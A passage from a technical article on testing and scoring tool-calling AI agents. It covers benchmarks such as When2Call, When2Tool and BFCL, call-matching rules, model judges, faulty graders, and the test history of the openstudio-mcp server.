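This produced 3,652 questions, of which 1,295 need a tool call, 1,062 need a follow-up question and 1,295 need an admission that the model can't help. The model chooses among these three responses and a direct answer, which is always wrong because it would have to be made up. An open model's choice is the response it assigns the highest probability. Commercial models don't usually make those probabilities available, so Ross and colleagues let them reply freely to 300 of the questions and had GPT-4 Turbo sort the replies.

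GPT-4o got 61% of When2Call's questions right, although it scored 84% on BFCL's irrelevance rows. The gap was wider for a 7-billion-parameter version of xLAM, which scored 80% on irrelevance and 43% on When2Call. Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call for 67% of the questions that came with no tools. These models date from 2024, and newer ones should do better. Still, the comparison shows that a good irrelevance score doesn't imply that a model asks when it should or admits what it can't do. Ross and colleagues estimated that about 8% of the questions were faulty, which is too few to explain gaps of this size.

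Adding When2Call examples to the training data of a 4-billion-parameter model raised its When2Call accuracy from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy on ordinary BFCL calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% because it had become too reluctant to call tools. A suite made up only of requests that shouldn't trigger a tool call would not have detected this drop.

When2Call has no rows like "Hello" or "What is the capital of France?", because its questions all need a tool or more information. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced When2Tool, a benchmark for requests that the model may be able to handle alone. It has 18 small simulated environments. Six involve calculation, six factual knowledge, and six following a procedure such as a piece of code. Each environment has 50 test tasks at each of three levels (easy, medium and hard), for a total of 2,700. "Is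 29 prime?" is easy and "Is 104729 prime?" is hard. The easy factual questions include the capital of France, and the hard ones are about invented places and events that no model could know.

The six models in the study, all from the open Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, called tools far too often. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, about two per task. An instruction to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. A stronger instruction, that tools were expensive and the model should use them sparingly, did reduce the number of calls, but on the wrong tasks as well:

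| Tasks | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 points |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 points |

These are averages over the six models. Accuracy fell nearly three times as much for each call saved on a hard task as for each call saved on an easy task. If the shop's developer responds to the failure on row 20 by adding "avoid unnecessary tool calls" to the prompt, the 15 call rows need another run.

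To find the cause, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, recorded just before the model starts to write, to predict whether the task needed a tool. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. So the activations contain the information, but the model often fails to use it. Starting the model's response with a sentence based on the classifier's prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. A team that uses a model through an API can't do this, because it has no access to the activations.

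When2Tool counts a tool as unnecessary if the model can get the answer right without it. A shop's developer should instead mark a call as unnecessary only when the answer doesn't depend on anything the shop decides. The request in row 6, for example, is about how long customers have to return something. Most models could produce a plausible answer without searching, perhaps 30 days, but the shop's rule may be 14 days, and it may have changed last week.

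### Pairs of rows for missing information

The shop's rows 11 and 18 could form a better test. "Cancel order 4425 please" includes the order number, so the agent should call cancel_order. "Cancel my order" doesn't, so the agent should ask for it. An agent that always calls cancel_order or always asks will pass only one of the two rows. To pass both, it has to notice when the number is missing.

BFCL contains hundreds of such pairs, because its missing-function and missing-parameter conversations are altered copies of the base ones. But *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that BFCL's scorer skips the turn on which the model is supposed to ask, because the reference answer for that turn is an empty list. The developers once checked for calls on these turns but removed the check after eight days, preferring to see whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.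 A model therefore gets no credit for asking and no penalty on that turn for guessing, though the guess may cause trouble later. If it asks again on a later turn instead of acting, it fails the whole conversation.

Liu and Han scored the skipped turns themselves. They selected 223 pairs in which the reference call changes something, such as an order or a file, checked each pair by hand, and recorded whether the model attempted a call of that sort. Their measure is the average of two rates:

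Decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does a model that never acts. Looking something up doesn't count as acting, so a model can check a customer's account before asking a question.

| Model | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy | BFCL's own score on the incomplete versions |
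|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |

Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.4 came first for decision accuracy and sixth on BFCL's score, where Qwen3.6-27B was first. Its lead in decision accuracy is small, and it held first place in only 78% of the statistical resamples. The gap between its two rankings is much less likely to be due to chance.

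Liu and Han added an instruction to GPT-5.4's prompt to act immediately and not ask clarifying questions. The model's BFCL score rose by 13.5 and 16 points on the two kinds of incomplete conversation, and by 23.5 points on the matching base conversations. Decision accuracy barely changed (up 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +4.8), because the model acted more often whether or not the request was complete. When a parameter was missing, it tried to change something without the information it needed on 22.8% of turns, up from 11.4%. A developer who tuned a prompt to raise the BFCL score could end up with an agent that cancels the wrong order more often.

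Pairs are easy to write for the shop. Besides row 11, five of the rows that change an order have a detail the developer could remove, such as the order number or the new address. Adding an incomplete version of each would raise the number of no-call rows from five to ten.

### Finding the gaps systematically

Even with a list of nine kinds, the developer still has to think of the individual requests. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose system is also known as TAI3, generates them from the tools' arguments. The idea comes from software testing, where a tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, called equivalence classes, and tries one input from each. For an argument that takes a month as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, 0 and 13 are invalid, and "last month" depends on today's date.

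Applied to the order_id argument of cancel_order, the method might give:

| Group | Examples of what a customer writes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4425; order no. 4425; forty-four twenty-five | Call cancel_order with 4425 |
| Invalid | 44; order ABC | Query the number |
| Underspecified | my order; the one from last week | Ask which order |

The shop's table has nothing in the middle group. None of its 20 customers gives an impossible order number, though real customers surely will.

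Feng and colleagues' system goes through these steps:

1. A language model divides the possible values of each argument into valid, invalid and underspecified, and then into equivalence classes. Each class is a cell in a grid.
2. For every cell, the model writes a plain request, called a seed task.
3. It rewrites the seed in several ways that are more likely to confuse an agent, and discards any version that changes the intent. One such strategy is to hesitate between two options before settling on one.
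4. A small language model estimates how hard each version is to interpret, and the system runs the hardest ones on the agent.
5. When a version causes an error, the system saves the strategy behind it for use on other arguments.

The estimate in step 4 uses the formula

score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁)

where u′ is the rewritten request and I₁, I₂ and so on are the pieces of text that spell out the original intent. The score is low when the small model finds it hard to recover the intent from the request. "Cancel 4426, no wait, that's my sister's, I mean 4425" would probably score lower than "Cancel order 4425".

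Feng and colleagues tested the method on 80 toolkit APIs with 233 arguments, from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. With five attempts per cell, it found at least one error in 46% to 85% of cells, depending on the field, the model and whether the cells were valid, invalid or underspecified. For agents using GPT-4o-mini in finance, it found errors in 61% of valid cells, 73% of invalid cells and 66% of underspecified cells. In one example, a user asked a smart-lock agent to let a guest in every week. The tool couldn't grant recurring access, so the agent gave the guest permanent access.

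Each percentage is the share of cells in which at least one of five deliberately awkward requests caused an error. It isn't a failure rate, because an agent could handle most requests in a cell and the cell would still count. The ranking and the saved strategies added less than one might expect. A simpler method that only rewrote the request repeatedly and reflected on the result usually came within 10 points.

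The grid is at least as useful for showing what a suite leaves out. Feng and colleagues compared their grid with existing benchmarks, including Agent-SafetyBench, whose 60 test cases for an email-sending tool covered only 4 of that tool's 35 cells. The shop's six tools have eight arguments in total, so even one class per group would make 24 cells, more than the table has rows. Some cells are pointless (it's hard to think of an invalid search query), but a developer could fill in the grid by hand in an hour and see which cells are empty. The list of kinds is still necessary because the method won't produce requests like "Hello" or a question about the capital of France, which don't involve any tool's arguments.

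### Reporting results by kind

Even a suite that covers every kind can hide a serious fault if the developer reports only the total. Here are four agents on the shop's table:

| Agent | Call rows passed (of 15) | No-call rows passed (of 5) | Pass rate | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent | 15 | 3 | 90% | 80% |
| Always calls a tool, and picks the right one if there is one | 15 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
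| Never calls a tool | 0 | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| Asks an unnecessary question on two call rows | 13 | 5 | 90% | 93% |

The agent that always calls a tool would cancel the neighbour's order and invent an order number for row 18, yet it passes three-quarters of the table. If the developer added 20 more rows with one obvious tool, the agent's pass rate would rise to 87.5% though its behaviour hadn't changed, while the average of the two groups' pass rates would stay at 50%.

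The shop's agent and the agent that asks unnecessary questions have the same pass rate, but the shop's agent needs to be more careful about calling tools and the other agent less careful.

Six of the nine kinds have only one row, so a separate percentage for each kind would make little sense. The developer can report the call rows and no-call rows separately, as 15 of 15 and 3 of 5, and list the failed rows by kind. "3 of 5" is less misleading than "60%" because changing one row's result would move the percentage by 20 points.

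## How is a tool call scored as right or wrong?

The shop agent's results, 15 of 15 call rows and 3 of 5 no-call rows, depend on both the agent and the grader. In row 9, a customer writes "Order 4431 arrived broken and I want my money back", and the table lists one expected call, request_refund. Suppose a new version of the agent calls get_order_status first and then requests the refund with the right order number and reason. The customer gets the same refund, but some common grading rules pass this trial, some fail it, and some give it half marks.

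### Exact matching

Under the strictest rule, a trial passes only if the agent's calls are identical to the expected ones, with the same names and arguments and nothing extra. This check takes one line of code and works well for row 1, where the grader compares only a tool name and an order number.

Text arguments are harder to score. In row 9, the expected reason is "arrived broken", but an agent might write "Item arrived broken" or "damaged on arrival", and an exact comparison would fail both. If the developer left the reason out of the comparison, the row would also pass when the agent wrote "customer changed their mind", a mistake that might leave the customer paying for return postage. The developer could instead list several acceptable values or compare the texts more loosely.

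### BFCL's syntax-tree check

BFCL, the Berkeley benchmark, lists acceptable values for each argument. Its checker turns the model's output into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a structure used to represent code. The tool's name is at the top and each argument is a branch below it, so spacing and argument order don't matter. The checker doesn't need to run the tool, and Patil and colleagues say the method scales easily to thousands of functions.

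Llama Stack's *feat*, a code change that added BFCL to Meta's toolkit for AI applications, includes a copy of the checker. It handles a single call in Python format like this:

1. Parse the output into a tree. If that fails, the call fails.
2. Compare the tool's name with the expected name.
3. Check that every argument the schema requires is there.
4. Reject any argument that is missing from the schema or from the answer key.
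5. Check each value's type. A whole number is fine where the schema wants a decimal, but the text "4440" isn't fine where it wants a number.
6. Look for each value in the row's list of allowed values. For text, the checker first removes spaces and some punctuation and ignores capitals.
7. Check that the model hasn't left out an optional argument, unless the answer key allows it.

The answer key for row 13 might allow only "12 Mill Lane, Leeds". Step 6 would also accept "12 mill lane leeds", but "12 Mill Ln, Leeds" would fail unless the row's author had added it to the key. Removing punctuation can also hide real mistakes. The checker deletes slashes, so it would read "1/2 Mill Lane, Leeds", a different address, as "12 Mill Lane, Leeds" and accept it.

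When a row expects several calls, the agent must make the same number of calls, and each expected call must match a different one of the agent's calls. One wrong call fails the whole row. The calls can come in any order, but the items inside a list argument must be in the expected order, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) also describes.

A no-call row passes if the checker finds no call in the output, even when the output doesn't parse. If a model that writes its calls as plain text wrote a call to cancel an order in row 18 but left out the closing bracket, the row would pass.

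The checker also records why a call failed. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses it to sort the responses of 18 models into seven outcomes, which would look like this in the shop:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Output doesn't parse | A call with no closing bracket |
| Wrong type | The order number as text |
| Invented name | A call to track_parcel |
| Unnecessary call | A help search for the capital of France |
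| Missing argument | request_refund without a reason |
| Wrong value | Order 4471 instead of 4417 |
| Correct | Order 4417 |

The agent's software can catch some of these errors before it runs a call, for example by checking the name and arguments against the schema. Wrong values and unnecessary calls are much harder to catch that way, so they deserve the most attention in a test.

The check is less reliable away from BFCL's own rows. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, needed to score tool calls from several datasets, including *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations written by people. They scored the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with BFCL's checker and with a repaired version:

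| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (single-turn) | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% |

Rescoring the same model output raised the score across all five datasets from 35% to 86%. In one rejected call, the model wrote "15 June" where the answer key had "15th June". In another, it left out a page number that defaulted to the expected value. The original checker also crashed on a common data type called "object" and counted those entries as failures. It rejected a table of numbers identical to the expected one because it treated the table's rows as alternative answers.

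The repaired checker may sometimes be too lenient, since it accepts some texts that are only similar to the key. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with unit tests, manual review and a model judge, but give no error rate for it. Still, an answer identical to the key should pass. If the shop's developer uses BFCL's checker, running the reference solutions through it first would reveal any that it wrongly fails.

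### Rows with several calls

Google's agent framework gives developers a choice of three rules. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines them as follows:

- EXACT, the default, requires the expected calls in the expected order, with none missing and none extra.
- IN_ORDER requires all the expected calls in the expected order, but allows others in between.
- ANY_ORDER requires all the expected calls in any order, and also allows others.

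Each turn of a conversation scores 1 or 0, and the row's score is the average over its turns. With a threshold of 0.8, a one-turn row passes only if that turn is right, but a five-turn row can pass with one turn wrong, even if that turn involves a refund.

No-call rows need EXACT because the other two modes allow extra calls. The list of expected calls for these rows is empty, so no expected call can be missing, and by these definitions IN_ORDER and ANY_ORDER pass the row whatever the agent does. The shop's original agent would score 20 out of 20, even though it invented an order number.

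Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* has the same three rules, a simpler one that checks only whether a named tool appears, and two scores between 0 and 1 called precision and recall. If A is the list of the agent's calls, E is the list of expected calls, and M is the number of calls that match, then:

Precision = M / |A|

Recall = M / |E|

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2M / (|A| + |E|)

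Extra calls lower precision, and missing calls lower recall. F1, which isn't one of Google Cloud's metrics but is common elsewhere, combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On a row where no call is expected, |E| is 0, so recall is undefined and the developer again needs a separate rule.

The score also depends on whether one expected call can match several of the agent's calls. For precision, Google Cloud counts the agent's calls that "also appear in the reference trajectory", the list of expected calls. If the shop's agent requested the same refund twice, both calls would count, and precision and recall would both be 100%. IN_ORDER and ANY_ORDER would also pass the double refund. To catch it, a grader has to cross off each expected call once it is matched, as BFCL's checker does. Precision would then be 50%.

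### Partial credit

In row 5, the customer asks about orders 4417 and 4402. If the agent looks up only 4417, it scores 0 under an all-or-nothing rule and 0.5 under a partial-credit rule.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, use both kinds of rule on the same outputs. For one row, their two scores for choosing tools are:

Strict precision = 1 if |A| = |E| and every tool name matches, otherwise 0

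Flexible precision = (number of calls in A with a matching tool name) / |A|

If the agent makes too few calls, the missing ones count as empty entries in A, so it can't raise its score by leaving calls out. Despite the name, strict precision ignores the arguments. A third score, strict parameter accuracy, is the share of calls whose name and arguments both match after some tidying, such as putting dates in one format. A fourth, flexible parameter accuracy, also accepts arguments that are similar enough to the expected ones. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, and it got these results:

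| Score | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Strict precision | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Flexible precision | 93.8% | 39.4% |
| Strict parameter accuracy | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| Flexible parameter accuracy | 52.4% | 26.1% |

The model usually picked the right tool for a single-turn request, but most of its calls didn't exactly match the expected arguments. For multi-turn conversations, strict precision requires every call in the conversation to be right. Seven of the eight models compared scored zero on this measure, so it was almost useless for ranking them.

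The looser argument score relies on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the length of that sequence, and a and e are the lengths of the agent's text and the expected text, the usual formula is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + e)

Liang and colleagues accept any score of 0.7 or higher. For row 9, "Item arrived broken" scores 0.8 against "arrived broken" and passes, as it should, but "damaged on arrival" scores 0. For row 13, "21 Mill Lane, Leeds" shares three of its four words with the expected address, so it scores 0.75 and would pass, and the parcel would go to the wrong house. *CONFETTI* instead scores text arguments with a trained model that compares meaning, which should do better on "damaged on arrival". However the shop scores reasons, it should compare addresses and order numbers strictly.

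Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. It considers a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. The difference matters to a developer who wants to see progress, but the customer gets no refund in either case. *PluginEval* (2026) scores each request all-or-nothing so that half-finished answers don't inflate the result. Partial credit therefore fits a capability suite, while all-or-nothing scoring fits a suite used to decide on a release.

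Recording the type of failure gives some of the benefit of partial credit without changing the score. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) does this for three models on 200 BFCL rows that need several calls. The model trained on the ToolACE dataset made the wrong number of calls on 36% of the rows, usually too few, compared with 10% and 5.5% for the other two. When the number of calls was right, each model got a name or value wrong on roughly 11% of those rows. A developer would fix an agent that stops too early differently from one that fills in the wrong values.

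"Recall" can also refer to different scores. *PluginEval* looks at the requests that need a call and defines recall as the share the agent gets completely right, so the shop's original agent has a recall of 15/15 and an accuracy of 18/20. Google Cloud calculates recall over the calls within a single trial.

### A language model as judge

Some things are too hard to check with code. In row 17, for example, code can confirm that the agent made no call, but would struggle to confirm that it told the customer it can't book a taxi. A language model can read the reply and decide.

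In ADK, the developer writes statements such as "The agent calls the GeoCoding tool before calling the GetWeather tool", and a judge model answers yes or no to each. The framework asks the judge several times (five in the examples) and takes the majority answer. A few lines of code can check the order of two calls, so this statement doesn't need a judge model. *UniACE* (2026) puts BFCL's matching rules into a judge's prompt, including the rule that the number of calls must match exactly, though a model, unlike a program, may not apply such rules the same way every time.

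Asking a model judge several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of five answers is wrong about 0.9% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong model as a judge of tool calls and gave up on it because it often passed calls whose values were subtly wrong. For example, a judge might pass a refund on order 4413 instead of 4431, so code should check the order number even if a model judges the reason for the refund.

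Experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' review agreed with 81.5% of the official benchmark verdicts, but those verdicts came from graders of all kinds, not only model judges.

Anthropic advises calibrating a judge closely against human experts, letting it answer "Unknown", and using a separate judge for each quality. It doesn't set a target for agreement, and the raw percentage can mislead. If the shop's developer grades 50 transcripts by hand, passing 45 and failing 5, a judge that passes everything agrees with them on 45, or 90%. A judge that passes 42 of the 45 good transcripts and fails 4 of the 5 bad ones agrees on 46, or 92%, but is far more useful because it catches most of the bad transcripts.

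Cohen's kappa shows the difference between these judges:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the person each pass a transcript. Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and about 0.62 for the other. These figures are rough because there are only five bad transcripts, so adding some deliberately bad ones would help.

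### One refund under every rule

The new version of the shop's agent called get_order_status and then request_refund, and row 9 expects only request_refund. To see both calls, the developer has to return a mocked order status instead of stopping at the first response. Assuming that the refund call itself matches, the trial scores as follows:

| Rule | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | 0 | There is an extra call |
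| BFCL's checker | 0 | The number of calls is wrong |
| Strict precision | 0 | The number of calls is wrong |
| Flexible precision | 0.5 | One of the two tool names matches |
| Precision | 0.5 | One of the two calls matches |
| F1 | 0.67 | 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) |
| Recall | 1 | The agent made the one expected call |
| IN_ORDER and ANY_ORDER | 1 | These rules allow extra calls |
| *PluginEval*'s rule | 1 | The required tool and its arguments are right |
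| Model judge | 0 or 1 | It depends on the statement |

A judge should pass the agent if the criterion is whether it requested the right refund, but might fail it if the criterion is whether it made only necessary calls. An F1 score of 0.67 passes if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.8.

The choice of matching rule can change the suite's pass rate substantially. Suppose the new version looks up the order before all six refunds, cancellations and address changes, and otherwise behaves as before. Under EXACT, it passes 12 of 20 rows, or 60%. Under ANY_ORDER, it passes all 20, because that rule also passes the two no-call rows where the agent wrongly calls a tool. Using ANY_ORDER for call rows and EXACT for no-call rows gives 18 of 20, the same 90% as the old version.

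### Should a test fix the sequence of calls?

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a particular sequence of tool calls. It has found such tests too rigid and brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. It says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. To show how inventive agents can be, it describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted this as a failure, though Anthropic considers the result better for the user.

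ADK recommends its trajectory rules for regression tests, workflows that need certain calls in a certain order, and tasks where a small deviation can change the result. It suggests EXACT when any deviation from a single path should count as a failure.

In practice, Google and Anthropic differ less than this suggests. ADK also offers IN_ORDER and ANY_ORDER matching for developers who want to leave the agent some freedom. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent lists three required calls (verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100, send a confirmation) and also checks that the ticket and refund records end up in the right state. The disagreement over grading the agent's path matters little when a test row expects one call and the agent makes only one.

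For longer trials, the score for a different path should depend on whether that path does any harm. Anthropic's advice is right for row 9, where the extra lookup takes a moment and changes nothing. A developer who adjusted the prompt until row 9 passed under EXACT could end up with an agent that no longer checks whether an order has shipped before trying to cancel it.

Google's advice is right when the order of the calls protects somebody. Suppose the shop required an identity check before every refund. An agent that paid first and checked afterwards could leave the same records as one that checked first, so a grader that looked only at the final records would pass both. The grader has to check the order of the calls, but IN_ORDER is enough for this, and it allows other lookups in between.

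The case for EXACT in regression tests is that it detects any change in behaviour. This helps after a small prompt edit, when one or two rows change and somebody can read the transcripts. It helps less after a switch to a new model, when harmless lookups could make six of the shop's rows fail at once. The developer might then be tempted to record the new calls as expected without checking them.

A good compromise for the shop is to score tools that change something more strictly than tools that only look something up. Calls to request_refund, cancel_order, update_address and escalate_to_human would have to match the expected calls exactly, with no extras or repeats. The agent would have to make any expected lookups but could add others, except on no-call rows, which would stay under EXACT. Under this rule the new version passes 18 rows and a double refund fails. To catch repeated lookups,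 the developer can report the number of calls separately, as ADK does with a count that doesn't affect whether a row passes.

### Faulty graders and faulty expected calls

Even a sensible scoring rule can give wrong verdicts if the evaluation software is broken. *Troubleshooting Empty Actual Tool Usage Logs in Google ADK Agent Evaluation*, a user report by YepingLi, describes a test for an agent that rolls dice and checks prime numbers. ADK's record of the agent's calls was always empty, and the test passed every time YepingLi left the list of expected calls empty, whatever reference reply the file gave.

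The report doesn't establish the cause, but the simplest explanation is that ADK was comparing one empty list with another. This fits the 0.333 score YepingLi quotes for the original test. One test case in the file has three messages, and only the first, "What can you do?", needs no tool. With an empty record, that message would match and the other two would fail, giving a score of one third.

If the same fault occurred in the shop's tests, all five no-call rows would pass and the other 15 would fail, so the developer would probably notice. But a suite containing only no-call rows would score 100%, giving nobody a reason to look for a fault. The developer can guard against this by adding one row that needs a call to every such suite, and stopping the run if the software records no call for that row.

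Other faults make agents look worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce research results. Anthropic says one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made the exact result impossible to reproduce. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold (the software around the model), the score was 95%. The 53-point increase can't all be attributed to the grading fixes, because the scaffold changed too.

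Anthropic also describes faulty tasks in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions got lower marks than models that ignored the stated goal.

Expected calls can be wrong too. Besides repairing the checker, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 (14%) of the 506 expected answers in *CONFETTI*. In one, a user asked for their savings balance, but the expected call contained their checking account number, so an agent could pass only by looking up the wrong account. The team also clarified 86 of the conversations, nearly always because the expected call contained a year that nobody had mentioned. Some errors probably remain, because GPT-5 screened the entries first and no person reviewed those it marked correct.

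Correcting grading errors can change conclusions about safety as well as accuracy. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes results for the original airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and for a verified subset without the grading errors. According to the leaderboard's *Key Findings*, agents' scores for safety and predictability improve almost universally on the verified subset. Some of the apparent safety problems in the original version were therefore grading errors.

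## What have published suites found?

openstudio-mcp is an MCP server for OpenStudio, a program that simulates how much energy a building uses. Through it, an engineer can ask an agent to add roof insulation to an office and see how the cooling load changes. NatLabRockies' *openstudio-mcp*, the project page from a US national laboratory, now lists more than 150 tools. The server had about 142 when its developers published the results of a month of testing. They included the rows that failed and the experiments that didn't work, so readers can check many of the project's conclusions against its own numbers.

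### One task, three wordings

The suite sends each request to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to a working copy of the server, then reads the names of the tools the agent called. According to *Testing Frameworks Summary*, the project's overview of its tests, the basic check is whether the expected tool is among them. The check ignores extra calls and arguments, so a shop agent tested this way would pass even if it looked up order 4471 instead of 4417. openstudio-mcp's *LLM Agent Testing*, the main report, lists the unchecked arguments as a gap.

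Most of the rows belong to what the developers call the progressive diagnostic. In its latest version, it covers 43 operations, each with three requests of increasing detail:

| Level | openstudio-mcp's example | The same idea in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| L1, vague | Add HVAC to the building | Cancel my order |
| L2, moderate | Add a VAV reheat system to all 10 zones | Cancel order 4425 please |
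| L3, explicit | Use add_baseline_system to add System 7 VAV reheat | Use cancel_order to cancel order 4425 |

(HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and VAV reheat is one kind of HVAC system.)

The level at which an operation fails suggests what needs fixing. If only L1 fails, the tool's description probably lacks the words that users would choose. If L2 fails too, the tool is hard to find even with some context. The developers also say that an L3 failure means the tool itself is broken, but a check on tool names can't establish that, because it tests only whether the agent calls the tool, not whether the tool works.

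The vague requests have a different problem, which is that some leave out information the agent needs to make the call. "Cancel my order" is a no-call row in the shop's table (row 18). As an L1 row, it would expect a call to cancel_order, so the shop's agent would pass by inventing an order number, and a more careful agent would fail. openstudio-mcp's earlier report, *LLM Testing Methodology, Implementation & Results*, describes the same problem with a request to import a floor plan that left out which file to use. The agent sometimes failed that row because it asked for the file, which the report calls correct.

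None of the ten test files is for requests that need no tool. Three guardrail tests forbid certain calls, but they are meant to stop the agent from writing building files itself instead of using the server's tools.

### From 44% to 95%

The two reports together give this history. It leaves out runs 8 and 9, which covered only 25 and 9 tests.

| Run | Date (2026) | Passed | Pass rate | Main change |
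|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 March | 22 of 50 | 44.0% | Starting point |
| 2 | 6 March | 75 of 90 | 83.3% | New server instructions, corrected file path |
| 3 | 7 March | 82 of 90 | 91.1% | Better tool descriptions |
| 4 | 7 March | 84 of 90 | 93.3% | None |
| 5 | 10 March | 103 of 107 | 96.3% | More tests, cleanup |
| 6 | 11 March | 153 of 159 | 96.2% | Progressive tests added |
| 7 | 12 March | 155 of 159 | 97.5% | Tests consolidated |
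| 10 | 19 March | 166 of 172 | 96.5% | New tools and descriptions |
| 11 | 20 March | 164 of 171 | 95.9% | Richer descriptions, tool search |
| 12 | 20 March | 163 of 170 | 95.9% | Every description at least 40 characters |
| 13 | 26 March | 160 of 167 | 95.8% | Bug fix, review of the tests |
| 14 | 28 March | 170 of 180 | 94.4% | Comparison of three models |
| 15 | 5 April | 123 of 129 | 95.3% | Progressive tests only |

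The main report attributes the 39-point jump in run 2 to a single prompt change, which told the agent how to avoid loops such as repeatedly listing files. But the earlier report shows that the developers also corrected a wrong path to the building model and added a preliminary check, while the suite grew from 50 tests to 90. The new instructions may well have helped most, but no run included only that change, so its share of the 39 points is unknown.

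Better tool descriptions in run 3 coincided with seven more passes out of 90. Run 4 had another two passes with no change to the code, which gives a rough idea of how much the score varies between runs.

A later round of description edits produced no measurable improvement. The developers edited the descriptions of about 35 tools, adding advice on when to use each one and how it differed from similar tools. *Benchmark*, the project's note on the experiment, reports 11 passes out of 15 both before and after the edits, with the same four failures. Eight of the 15 rows tested pairs of similar tools, and all eight had passed beforehand, so they couldn't improve. The other seven were listed under "L1 Failures", but three of them had also passed before the edits. Without the "before" run, the developers could have mistaken those three passes for improvements caused by the edits.

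The agent passed 170 of 180 tests (94.4%) in March and 123 of 129 (95.3%) in April. The higher April rate doesn't prove that the agent improved, because the April run left out the categories with the lowest pass rates. In March, the agent passed 33 of 37 multi-step workflows and 21 of 26 requests taken from the project's workflow guides, compared with 103 of 104 progressive tests. On progressive tests alone, the pass rate fell from 99.0% to 95.3%. This doesn't prove that the agent got worse either, because the developers had added 25 progressive tests between the two runs.

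On the same day as run 15, the developers tried CodeMode, a feature that hides the tools behind three general ones and has the model write Python code to call them. The pass rate dropped to 31 of 129, or 24.0%. The developers think CodeMode clashed with Claude Code's own system for finding tools. The grader checks which tool names were called, so the comparison is fair only if it also recognises calls made inside the Python code. Even if it doesn't, there was clearly a problem, because the tests took 2.4 times as long and cost 2.4 times as much. The developers left CodeMode off by default.

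### The rows that still fail

Three of April's six failures involve edit_measure, which changes a "measure" (OpenStudio's name for a script that modifies a building model). The agent called add_zone_equipment instead at all three levels, even when the request named edit_measure. Those failures lowered the pass rate by only 2.3 points, so the suite still met its 95% target although the agent never called edit_measure.

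Two of the other failures came from vague requests. For "What zones are in this model?", at least three tools could give a reasonable answer. The last failure came from an explicit request about the priority of equipment in a zone. That request had passed before, and the developers suspect the failure was a one-off.

In March, nine of the ten failures were calls to the wrong tool and one was a timeout. Several involved run_qaqc_checks and validate_model, which both check a building model for problems. *Benchmark* describes validate_model as a reasonable choice when a request says only to check the model for issues. The agent passed both test cases that specified whether the check came before or after a simulation. A second person labelling the vague request would probably have disagreed with the expected call.

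The March run also compared three of Anthropic's models, with no retries:

| | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 180 tests | 160 | 170 | 170 |
| 104 progressive tests | 97 | 103 | 104 |
| 26 requests from workflow guides | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| Cost at list prices | $11.21 | $18.96 | $32.23 |

openstudio-mcp's developers chose Sonnet as the default because Opus cost 1.7 times as much for the same total. They also argue that if the most expensive model does no better on the workflow-guide requests, the requests must be ambiguous. That's plausible, especially given the overlapping tools, but these models also share a developer and perhaps some habits. The table also leaves out the models' version numbers, which makes the comparison hard to repeat.

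### Grafana's stricter check

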